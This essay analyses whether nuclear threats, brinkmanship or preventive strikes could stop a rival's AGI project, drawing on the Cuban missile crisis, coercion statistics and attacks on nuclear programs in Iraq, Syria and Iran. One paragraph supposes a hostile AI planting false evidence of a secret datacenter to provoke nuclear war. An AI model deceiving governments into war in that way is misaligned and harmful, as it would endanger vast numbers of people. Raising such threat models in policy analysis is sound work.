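No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a restraint known as the *nuclear taboo*. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam without using one, though neither North Korea nor North Vietnam could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Scholars disagree about how much of this restraint comes from moral revulsion and how much from prudence. It also affects what officials are willing to say. *Standoffs* gives the example of the 1999 campaign against Serbia, in which no senior American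 official, as far as Sechser and Fuhrmann know, suggested that nuclear weapons might be an option. A president who wanted to use one on an AI datacenter would be asking officers to end more than eighty years of restraint over something that had not yet hurt anyone.

If a government tried to get around the nuclear taboo by using a small weapon on a remote site, where it would kill few civilians, the target would still have no obvious reason to expect only one strike. Schelling valued the taboo because both sides can recognise "none" as a limit without discussing it, whereas nobody has agreed on how many nuclear weapons, or how large, would count as a limited attack.

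### Whether a great power would obey

In 2023 a forum writer known as titotal replied to Yudkowsky's article with a thought experiment. In it, Xi Jinping decides that AI is an imminent danger to everyone. He threatens to bomb Silicon Valley's datacenters unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months. titotal put the chance that Washington would comply at less than 1%.

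China's threat in this example is conventional, but titotal calls it nuclear blackmail because bombing American soil could easily end in nuclear war. An openly nuclear ultimatum would carry a worse punishment but be harder to believe.

titotal expects Washington to suspect a bluff. Washington would also expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums, from China and from any other country that had seen the tactic work, until it had in effect given up its sovereignty. A world with many such threats might be likelier to end in war than a world in which the United States had refused the first one. It might even speed up its AI research, in the hope that AI could defend it against nuclear weapons, while cutting corners on safety and hiding its datacenters. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down with nothing to show for it, or attack.

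The harm that a target expects from further demands is part of *X*, the harm it expects if it stops. Suppose the project is worth 50 and the punishment is 100. The target loses 115 if it continues and a strike is certain, and 50 plus *X* if it stops. So if it expects to lose more than 65 through later concessions after giving in, it will refuse even a threat that it fully believes.

Yudkowsky answers that the threat would not be a bluff, because states that thought large training runs were lethal would strike even if nuclear retaliation were certain. This addresses the suspicion of bluffing but not the fear of further demands. titotal concedes that the threat might make sense to someone nearly certain of doom, but is writing for the larger number of people who are not.

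Yudkowsky mostly explains why the threatening states would strike, while titotal explains why the target would refuse to close its datacenter. Both could be right, in which case the threat would fail and the states would go to war.

Yudkowsky's plan has an advantage over the ultimatum in the thought experiment. His ban would bind the states that enforce it, so China would have shut down its own large training runs before it threatened anyone else's. A country that joined would not be letting a rival win the AI race, which makes X smaller. titotal replies that a nuclear power which refused to join would recreate the original standoff. titotal also thinks a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have gentler ways to deal with a holdout, such as sanctions, cutting off its chips or internet access, and spending enormous sums on safety research.

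That seems right about most holdouts. Few countries could build a frontier AI without imported chips, and a coalition that included the United States and China would control nearly all of them. It offers less reassurance about a holdout that makes its own chips, and the two countries with the best prospects of making them are also the most likely holdouts.

### Threatening a risk of war

According to Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Henry Kissinger argued in 1957 that threats to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because they created such a high risk of Armageddon.

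Thomas Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance." Without promising to start a nuclear war, a state can keep taking steps that make one more likely, through an accident or a loss of control, until its rival gives in. This is called *brinkmanship*. Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017) traces the word to the Democratic politician Adlai Stevenson, who was mocking the Eisenhower administration's talk of going to the brink of war.

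Schelling imagined two mountaineers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But either can move closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, and the one less willing to risk a fall will give in first.

The earlier figures show how this contest might go. Suppose the threatening state sees a 50% chance that it will lose 100 if the rival's project continues, an expected loss of 50. It would lose nothing if the rival stopped and 100 in a nuclear war, so it should accept up to a 50% risk of war to make the rival stop. The rival values its project at 50, and in a nuclear war it would lose the project and another 100. If it has nothing to fear from stopping, it should accept a risk of war of only up to about 33%, so it would give in first.

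However, if the rival has a moderate fear of what will happen after it complies, and so expects to lose 30 by stopping, its limit rises to about 53% and the threatening state gives in first instead.

A government that expects extinction would have a strong advantage in this contest. If it counts extinction as a loss of 1,000 and puts the chance at one half, it should accept any risk of nuclear war. A rival that understood this could not hope to outlast it. But a rival that thinks the fear of extinction is absurd or feigned will expect the government to back down at about the same point as any other.

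Brinkmanship is therefore a more believable threat than a nuclear ultimatum, but it is still dangerous. Neither side knows how much risk the other will accept, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own tolerance. The risk of nuclear war could pass 30% while each side was still waiting for the other to back down.

Whether the risk is real depends on how wars start. A contributor to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among scholars of international security, notes that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of war that nobody decided on. If leaders usually keep control, brinkmanship is less dangerous than it looks and does not frighten opponents. The political scientist Robert Powell similarly objected that when leaders control their weapons, the threat still depends on somebody acting irrationally.

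In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott accept that using nuclear weapons almost always requires a leader's decision, even after an accident, but argue that people under great stress may well choose badly. A leader may overreact to an accident, lose self-control after a humiliation, or misread something a rival's subordinates did without orders. Since nobody can be sure what an angry and frightened leader will do, each side in a crisis can have leverage over the other without giving up control.

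This fits Schelling's purpose better than a doomsday machine does, but it also makes the threat's effect harder to control. A government that sends a ship or puts bombers on alert can't decide how frightened the other leader will be, or whether fear will make him give in or lash out.

### How brinkmanship over AGI might run

As of late 2026, American companies are ahead, so China has more reason to make such a threat. A crisis might go like this:

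1. Chinese intelligence concludes that an American company is close to fully automating its AI research. Beijing privately asks Washington to stop the work and admit inspectors. Washington says that people are still in charge of the research, which may be true.
2. Beijing makes the demand public and sets a date. Its leaders would now find it embarrassing to back down, and so would the American president.
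3. China starts to interfere with shipping around Taiwan. Ferguson suggests that it could simply claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports and challenge the United States to resist. He thinks China might do this to gain control of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, but it would also threaten the American supply.
4. The American navy escorts merchant ships. Both countries send submarines to sea and move bombers and missile launchers, partly for safety and partly so that the other side will notice.
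5. Something goes wrong. Two ships collide, a pilot fires on an aircraft, or technicians find foreign software in a military network. Each government has to decide whether the other one meant it.
6. One side gives in, they agree on a trade, or the fighting spreads.

Nobody has to threaten nuclear war at any of these steps. China's leverage comes from American fear that the fifth step will go badly, and it works only if Americans fear that more than stopping the project.

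The project would also keep running during the confrontation. Its chips are already installed, so a blockade might take months to slow it down. If the confrontation carries a 2% risk of nuclear war every week and the company needs 26 weeks to reach superintelligence, the total risk is about 41%. A government that would accept a risk of 53% could hold out until its company finished. Waiting therefore brings one side closer to winning, whereas in an ordinary standoff it wears down both. China could respond by raising the risk faster, but that would give everyone less time to correct a mistake.

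The president would find it hard to satisfy China's demand even if he wanted to. After the fourth step, he might tell the company to stop, but Beijing would want proof before it recalled its ships. He would have to let foreign inspectors into an American laboratory while Chinese submarines were at sea. He would also be under pressure to use the company's best models for a war that might be about to begin.

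titotal raises another danger, which is that an AI might want the war. A system that hoped to get rid of people, and that could survive a nuclear exchange somewhere, would not need to build any weapons. It could plant false evidence that a nuclear power was hiding a forbidden datacenter and let the others react. This requires an AI that is already hostile and very capable, so it is not a reason to expect that brinkmanship would fail in a first crisis. But it does mean that a standing policy of going to the brink over secret datacenters would give such a system an easy opportunity.

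Sechser and Fuhrmann think brinkmanship is rarer than Schelling's theory suggests, because leaders dislike giving up control and often accept political defeat instead.

### Do nuclear states get their way?

Two statistical studies in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, concluded that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools for compellence. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, concluded that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal has an advantage in a crisis.

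Sechser and Fuhrmann used a list of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. Some threats came from several states together, so the list produces 242 pairs of challenger and target. In 49 of these, the challenger had nuclear weapons. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. *Standoffs*, which came later, gives these results:

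| Comparison | Nuclear challenger | Other challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all targets | 20% | 32% |
| Success rate after adjusting for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| Adjusted success rate, targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Challenger made a show of force during the crisis | 78% | 74% |

They claim that nuclear weapons don't make threats more effective. They do not conclude that the weapons make threats less effective, because the gap could be chance once they adjust for conventional power, the stakes and other factors. They got the same result with looser definitions of success that allowed some fighting or partial compliance. The figures on shows of force also suggest that nuclear states are not using their weapons to push harder in crises, although a theory of brinkmanship would predict that they do.

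Kroenig's theory is that a state with more nuclear weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one. In the earlier contest, the threatening state would accept up to a 50% risk of nuclear war, and its rival up to about 53%. If superiority cut the threatening state's loss in such a war from 100 to 80, its limit would rise to about 63%, and the rival would give in first. Kroenig tested the theory on a widely used database of international crises and found that states with a nuclear advantage won more often, including when both sides had nuclear weapons.

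In a blog debate that followed, Kroenig (2013) criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. He wrote that almost nothing in it predicts whether a threat succeeds, and that the few significant results in the appendix imply that weak states coerce more effectively than strong ones. He took this as a sign that the coding was flawed. He also objected that Sechser and Fuhrmann were refuting a view nobody held, since theorists had accepted for fifty years that nuclear threats are hard to believe and had moved on to explaining how states make them anyway.

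A reader replied that conventional strength was significant in only 1 of the 69 statistical models in the appendix. Kroenig counted 7, and said that having nuclear weapons was a significant disadvantage for the challenger in 10 of 29 models. If two people can count the same appendix so differently, the evidence is probably too weak to guide a decision about nuclear war.

Sechser and Fuhrmann also object, with good reason, that about 85% of the crises in Kroenig's database contain no coercive threat. When Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo in 1964, the Soviet Union only denounced the rescue, but the database counts the episode as an American victory and a Soviet defeat. It also counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, but the United States won that war only after Iraq had rejected its ultimatum to leave Kuwait, so compellence had failed.

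The two studies also address different questions. Nuclear superiority could help a state win more crises even if nuclear states' explicit demands succeed no more often than other states' demands. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises work in several ways, which would help explain why the results depend on which cases a researcher includes.

Both studies also suffer from *selection effects*, because governments choose which crises to enter. Perhaps nuclear weapons work so well that rivals give way before anyone threatens them, leaving only the hard cases to study. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs of this and found that nuclear states were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership, which targets usually care about most. A statistical model that allowed for selection did not change their result. But Downes and Glaser argue that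 states enter and leave crises according to their interests and military strength, so those still in a confrontation as it escalates are likely to be fairly evenly matched. A study of such confrontations could then miss much of the effect of nuclear weapons.

The samples are very small. Only ten of the nuclear states' 49 threats succeeded. Even if the cases were independent, which they are not, this 20% success rate would be consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 34%. Most of the targets had no nuclear weapons. Only four of the failed threats were made against a nuclear-armed state: three Soviet demands on China, in 1969 and 1979, and India's demand in 2001 that Pakistan suppress terrorist groups. None of these demands required the target to give up something it thought would decide its future.

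If Kroenig is right, superiority helps the United States, which has several times as many nuclear warheads as China. That might make an American threat against a Chinese project somewhat more effective. But for now China has the stronger motive to threaten, and it has the smaller arsenal. Superiority reduces a state's losses in a war only if it lets the state destroy many of its enemy's weapons before they launch. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, addresses the same dispute and, as its title suggests, emphasizes whether a state's weapons would survive an attack. By that standard, China's mobile missiles and submarines matter more than its total number of warheads.

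### The Cuban missile crisis

The best historical case for such a threat is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which ended with the Soviet Union removing its nuclear missiles from Cuba. Kennedy's public warning in September 1962 came too late to stop the deployment already under way. After he received photographs of the missile sites in mid-October, his advisers first leaned toward an air strike, but the air force could not promise to destroy every missile.

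On October 22 Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. He demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and said that the United States would answer any missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere with a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. This explicit nuclear threat was meant to deter the Soviet Union from firing the missiles. He did not say that he would start a nuclear war if they stayed. The pressure to remove them came from the blockade, the troops gathering in Florida, and the chance that the crisis would escalate beyond either side's control.

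Several incidents during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have led to nuclear war. On October 27, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles. American destroyers dropped small warning charges on a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts another officer talked its captain out of firing it. Pauly and McDermott also mention several false warnings of missile attack. Years later, Americans learned that the Soviet force in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which it might have used against an invasion.

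In each of these incidents, someone still had a choice. Kennedy's advisers had agreed in advance to bomb an anti-aircraft site if it shot down a U-2, but when one was shot down, Kennedy decided to wait. That supports Pauly and McDermott's view that accidents raise the danger but leaders still have to decide what to do. It also means the outcome depended on who was deciding. Kennedy later put the chance of war between one in three and even.

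Khrushchev announced on October 28 that he would remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised only not to invade Cuba, but his brother Robert had privately told the Soviet ambassador the night before that American Jupiter missiles in Turkey would also be gone within a few months, provided that Moscow kept quiet about it. The missiles left Turkey the following April. Kennedy's advisers hid this concession for years, so many people concluded from the crisis that a president who stands firm at the brink will win without making concessions.

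Sechser and Fuhrmann include Cuba in their data but do not list it as a failure, so it must be one of the ten successes. They count a threat as successful if the target met the demands, regardless of what the target received in return.

It is also hard to say how much nuclear weapons contributed to Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. The United States had far more of them, which fits Kroenig's theory, but it also had overwhelming conventional superiority in the Caribbean. Khrushchev could not have held Cuba against an invasion without using nuclear weapons, so he would have had reason to be afraid even if Kennedy's arsenal had been no larger than his own.

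### What an AGI crisis would lack

Kennedy could show the world what he was objecting to. On October 25, after the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations declined to say whether the launch sites existed, his American counterpart, Adlai Stevenson, displayed photographs of them in the Security Council. Foreign diplomats could not tell from a photograph of a datacenter what the chips inside were doing.

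Compliance was also simple. Soviet crews dismantled the launchers and loaded the missiles onto ships, and American aircraft photographed the missiles on deck as the ships sailed home. Castro refused to let inspectors into Cuba, but this mattered less once the missiles were visibly at sea. An AI company that turned off its machines, by contrast, would still have its algorithms and saved models, and could turn the machines on again the next week.

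The missiles that Khrushchev agreed to remove from Cuba in 1962 were thousands of miles from the Soviet Union, and Soviet crews had been working on the sites for only a few weeks. He was giving up something he had not had that summer. A demand to stop an AGI project would apply to activity on the rival's own territory, in an industry it had built up over many years.

The blockade of Cuba gave Kennedy an option stronger than a speech and weaker than an air raid. Ships carrying more weapons had to turn back or force a confrontation at sea, and while their captains waited for orders, the two governments had time to write to each other. Stopping chip shipments is the nearest equivalent. It might work well against a project that is still being built, but one that already has its chips can continue for a while without more. Cyberattacks might work in that case, but hacking a training run does not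 give the other side an obvious way to stop and wait.

Finally, Kennedy could easily give up the Jupiter missiles. They were obsolete, he had already thought about removing them, and American submarines could soon do the same job from the Mediterranean. A government that asks its rival to stop building AGI would probably have to offer to stop its own companies. Those companies employ thousands of people and have investors who expect a return, so the government could hardly keep that concession secret.

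## Past attacks on rivals' weapons programs

President Kennedy got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba without attacking them, and within three months he was asking what to do about China's effort to build a nuclear bomb. Several governments since the 1940s have had to decide how to respond to a rival's weapons program. Some attacked it, and others accepted that the rival would have the weapon.

### How often states attack

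*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It counts a state as having seriously considered an attack if a leader or minister authorised one, argued for one in private, or asked another country to help with one. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

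Between 1942 and 2007, states made 16 military attacks to delay nuclear weapons programs, all but two of them during wars that had already begun. Israel made the two peacetime attacks, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). Horschig (2024), in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, counts 70 attacks since 1942 because she includes assassinations, sabotage and hacking. Assassination was the most common method in her count, ahead of air strikes.

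Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers. But they grouped attacks with plans that were never carried out, and a government can plan an attack without risking retaliation. The targets they studied also had no nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's later survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes several cases in which the likely consequences of an attack influenced a government's decision to hold back.

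The estimates are also imprecise. Fox and colleagues reran the 2010 analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same coefficient for past violent conflict, about 2.8, with a standard error of about 1.0. The plausible range is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so past fighting probably makes an attack more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries fired missiles at each other in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Their forecast eventually failed, but the attack followed direct fighting, as their theory predicts.

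### The American debate over the Soviet bomb

Until August 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power and could have bombed the Soviet program without risking nuclear retaliation. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

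Truman never adopted the idea, and he would have had trouble carrying it out. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and did not know where many of the Soviet plants were. The Soviet army could also have overrun Western Europe in response. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing.

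After the first Soviet test, more people called for a preventive war, including some in high office. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in an August 1950 speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The White House disowned the speech. The air force suspended the head of its war college after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week. A major policy review that spring had already rejected a surprise attack, because many Americans would find it repugnant and it probably would not make Moscow give in.

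Eisenhower wondered in a 1953 memo whether his duty to future generations might require him to start a war at the best moment. The next year, a Pentagon study group suggested considering deliberately starting a war with the Soviet Union before it had a large force of hydrogen bombs. But Eisenhower asked his senior officers what anyone would do with a ruined and starving country stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and by early 1955 his official policy ruled out preventive war.

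When the United States was safest from nuclear retaliation, it had too few bombs and too little intelligence to destroy the Soviet nuclear program. By the time it had thousands of bombs, the Soviet Union could retaliate. A government watching a rival's AI project could face the same timing problem.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

According to one of his advisers, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to trace his response. Kennedy mused to the head of his arms control agency that an "anonymous airplane" could take out China's nuclear facilities, since there were only a couple of them. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later said this was just talk, but the documents show that officials drew up plans.

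In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China into signing a ban on nuclear tests, ranging from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade, conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Curtis LeMay, an air force general with a reputation for belligerence, wrote in his covering note that open force was unrealistic because China might retaliate and, even if forced to sign, might not keep its word. He thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly backed down.

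In July 1963 Kennedy therefore had his envoy, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because countries without one shouted the loudest.

Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs planned a conventional air attack, which would have needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear one as well. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far into China without Chinese forces shooting down their planes. After the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, he did not want another operation based on hope.

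In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed the first detailed comparison by a civilian official of the benefits and drawbacks of attacking China's nuclear sites. He concluded that an attack would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground behind better air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States might also have failed to find all the sites. In an earlier study he had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States.

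Johnson was right to worry about missing sites. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor they thought was at Baotou. It used enriched uranium instead, and the main known source was a plant at Lanzhou that Johnson had described as unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish. The plant had produced its first good material that January, and a raid on Baotou alone would have left it running. In late August the CIA's analysts predicted that China would not test a bomb before 1965, but China tested one on October 16.

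On September 15, a month before the test, President Lyndon Johnson's secretaries of state and defense, the head of the CIA and Bundy agreed that it would be better to let China test than to attack unprovoked and without allies. They would consider bombing the sites only if the United States and China were already fighting. Johnson approved this the same day and also agreed to sound out Moscow again. The Soviet ambassador told Bundy that a Chinese bomb had no importance for either the Soviet Union or the United States.

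In January 1963 Kennedy considered a nuclear China "intolerable", but 20 months later Johnson decided not to attack its nuclear program. Burr and Richelson think Johnson's main reason was that he did not want a war with China. He was also running in the 1964 election as the peace candidate. They judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since China did not use its bomb to launch a wave of aggression. That seems right in hindsight, although officials in 1964 could not be sure of it.

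### The Soviet hints of 1969

The roles were reversed in 1969, during the Soviet Union's border conflict with China. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Soviet officials also asked other communist parties for their views. In September Victor Louis, a Moscow journalist with ties to the KGB, suggested in a London newspaper that the Soviet Union might carry out such a strike.

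Burr and Richelson say Moscow's real intent remains unknown, while Fuhrmann thinks the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China. According to Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, the defence minister favoured a massive nuclear attack, but other officers warned that this could lead to an endless war with a huge country. China also had a few nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union could not be certain of destroying them all. Washington declined to approve a strike and said publicly that it would be deeply concerned if the quarrel escalated.

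The timing suggests that the nuclear hints helped bring Beijing to talks. In March the Chinese had refused even to take a phone call from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. On September 11 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, met him at Beijing airport, and formal talks opened on October 20. But the Soviet Union was also reinforcing its army on the border, and its troops had badly beaten a Chinese unit in Xinjiang in August. Nobody can separate the effect of the hints from that of those events.

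China conceded little beyond agreeing to talk. It gave up no territory, the negotiations stalled for years, and Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet demands of 1969 as failures. The Soviet Union had not demanded that China give up its nuclear program, and China kept building nuclear weapons. It also dug shelters under its cities and improved its relations with the United States, which Nixon welcomed for his own reasons.

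Fuhrmann describes several other plans that came to nothing.

| Attack considered | What happened |
|---|---|
| Egypt on Israel's Dimona reactor, 1967 | Israel attacked Egypt's airfields before Egypt could act |
| The Soviet Union on a South African nuclear plant, 1970s | Moscow asked Washington for help and did not get it |
| India on Pakistan's enrichment plant, 1980s | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, but India called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of condemnation |
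| The United States on North Korea's nuclear sites, 1994 | Officials expected a costly war, and the two governments made a deal |

The early Soviet Union and North Korea show that a state does not need nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet army could threaten Western Europe, and North Korean artillery could shell Seoul.

### Iraq in 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq had little power to retaliate because it was at war with Iran, whose aircraft had slightly damaged the reactor the previous September. When Libya proposed a revenge attack on Dimona, Iraq showed little interest.

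Israel's raid on Iraq's French-built reactor may have delayed an Iraqi bomb very little. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and France would probably have cut off its fuel if Iraq had tried. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have produced three, four or five bombs, but that estimate now looks doubtful.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that the attack on the Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, and the new program was badly run, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

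Defenders of the raid point out that Saddam wanted a bomb before 1981. In a 1979 recording that American forces later captured, he imagined an Arab bomb deterring Israel from using its own during a long conventional war. On this view, the raid only made him look for another way to get what he already wanted. It also frightened off his main supplier, France, which gave Iraq's nuclear program no more help. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then the American defense secretary, thanked the Israeli air force's former commander and said the raid had made the Gulf War easier.

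These accounts can be reconciled. Saddam could have wanted a bomb in 1979 but organised a serious effort to build one only after Israel destroyed his reactor. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* says the raid succeeded in destroying the reactor but was arguably a strategic failure. Nobody can know how far Iraq would have got if the reactor had survived, with French technicians and international inspectors watching it.

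Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor appears to have made the Iraqi nuclear program harder to see. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, it missed several nuclear sites because it did not know where they were or even that they existed. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief on the case, warns that a strike can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. An AI developer that lost a large datacenter would have a similar reason to hide what was left.

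### Syria in 2007

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, which Syria was building with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the US Air Force could have destroyed it easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback".

Syria did not retaliate, although it had missiles and chemical weapons that could reach Israeli cities and could have hit back much more effectively than Iraq could in 1981. Israel stayed officially silent about the raid until 2018, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, deny that he had lost a reactor and avoid having to avenge it. Syria bulldozed the site, and few foreign leaders complained about the raid.

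Syria is not known to have tried to rebuild the reactor before Assad's government fell in December 2024. The civil war that began in 2011 and Syria's heavy dependence on foreign help may also explain this, so the raid may be less of a success than it appears, even though it looks like the most successful of these attacks. American intelligence officials also had low confidence in 2008 that the reactor was part of a weapons program, partly because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. It is therefore unclear whether the raid prevented a Syrian bomb.

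A state that hacks a training run could try to copy Israel's silence, but this would not work for dozens of burning datacenters.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran was a harder target because it had learned from Iraq's experience and spread its program over several sites, one of them under a mountain near Qom. It also had hundreds of missiles that could reach Israel. On June 13, 2025, the day after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel attacked nuclear sites and killed several scientists. According to a Georgia Tech analysis, states had usually killed scientists in secret, but Israel took responsibility and bombed the program at the same time. On June 22, the United States bombed three sites with heavier weapons than Israel had.

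Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American base in Qatar after giving warning. A ceasefire began on June 24.

Officials disagreed about the damage. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. A leaked early assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a delay of a few months, and a week later a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. In November, the BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) concluded that Israel had incapacitated all three countries' programs.

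On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives Iran's alleged pursuit of nuclear weapons as the reason. This time Iran fired at targets across the Gulf, including Amazon's datacenters. The United States and Israel had apparently judged that they could bear Iran's retaliation, a judgment that is harder to make about a country with nuclear weapons.

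The bombing badly damaged Iran's facilities, but the uranium may have survived. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026), from late October, puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. With further enrichment, that could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

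IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told Sputnik in July that he believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear sites. But a month earlier, his agency had said in a confidential report that it had no information about the stockpile, according to Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that inspectors had been unable to visit the sites hit the previous June. Grossi has also called communication with Tehran "broken", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief pushes Iran for answers on bombed nuclear sites*.

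This makes it hard to say how the attacks affected Iran's resolve. In October Grossi saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the sites bombed in either year. Its leaders may have decided that rebuilding would only lead to more bombing, or they may be waiting or working somewhere else. The attackers destroyed much of what they could see but now know less about the most dangerous material. Saved copies of an AI model would be even harder to account for.

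### Targets that already have nuclear weapons

Unlike American and Chinese AI projects, none of the three programs above belonged to a state with nuclear weapons. The nearest thing to an exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona during the Gulf War and missed by a wide margin. Nuclear powers do face lesser attacks, such as the 2022 cyberattacks on American national laboratories that Horschig lists. The record therefore supports the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder more than it supports air strikes.

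Nuclear weapons may not explain the whole pattern. An attacker that wants to stop a country from getting the bomb has less reason to strike once the country has it. Israel also had only one main site to destroy in each of its attacks on Iraq and Syria. Relative power may also matter. *Replication Data for: Unfair fights*, which accompanies a study of shifts in power, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when one side starts out much stronger than when rivals are near parity. The United States and China are far more evenly matched than Israel and Syria were.

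The three conditions in Fuhrmann and Kreps's data fit an American attack on China better than a Chinese attack on the United States. China is autocratic, and all past strikes on states without nuclear weapons were against undemocratic governments. But the two countries have not fought each other since the Korean War. Most attacks on nuclear programs took place during wars, and Johnson's advisers would have considered bombing China's nuclear sites only if the two countries were already at war. A war over Taiwan would therefore probably make strikes on datacenters much more likely.

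Fuhrmann names only three cases in which people seriously discussed attacking a nuclear-armed state's program and no attack followed: the American debate of the 1950s, the Soviet one in 1969 and Libya's plan in 1981. If each case had an even chance of leading to an attack, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that none of them did. Governments may also have kept other cases secret. The arms control official's 1964 comments recalling Kennedy's remark about an anonymous airplane stayed classified for 30 years.

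Selection effects are a problem here too. If fear of a raid kept a government from ever starting a nuclear program, there was nothing to attack and probably little evidence for historians to find.

None of these cases involved a nuclear power building something new that its rival thought would be decisive. The closest Cold War parallel may be the American missile defense program that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, called it an attempt to disarm his country. The Soviet Union protested, negotiated and worked on ways to defeat the defenses, but did not bomb American laboratories. It had years to respond, and many scientists doubted that the system would work. A government that expected a rival to build superintelligence within months would have much less time to respond and would not expect the project to fail.

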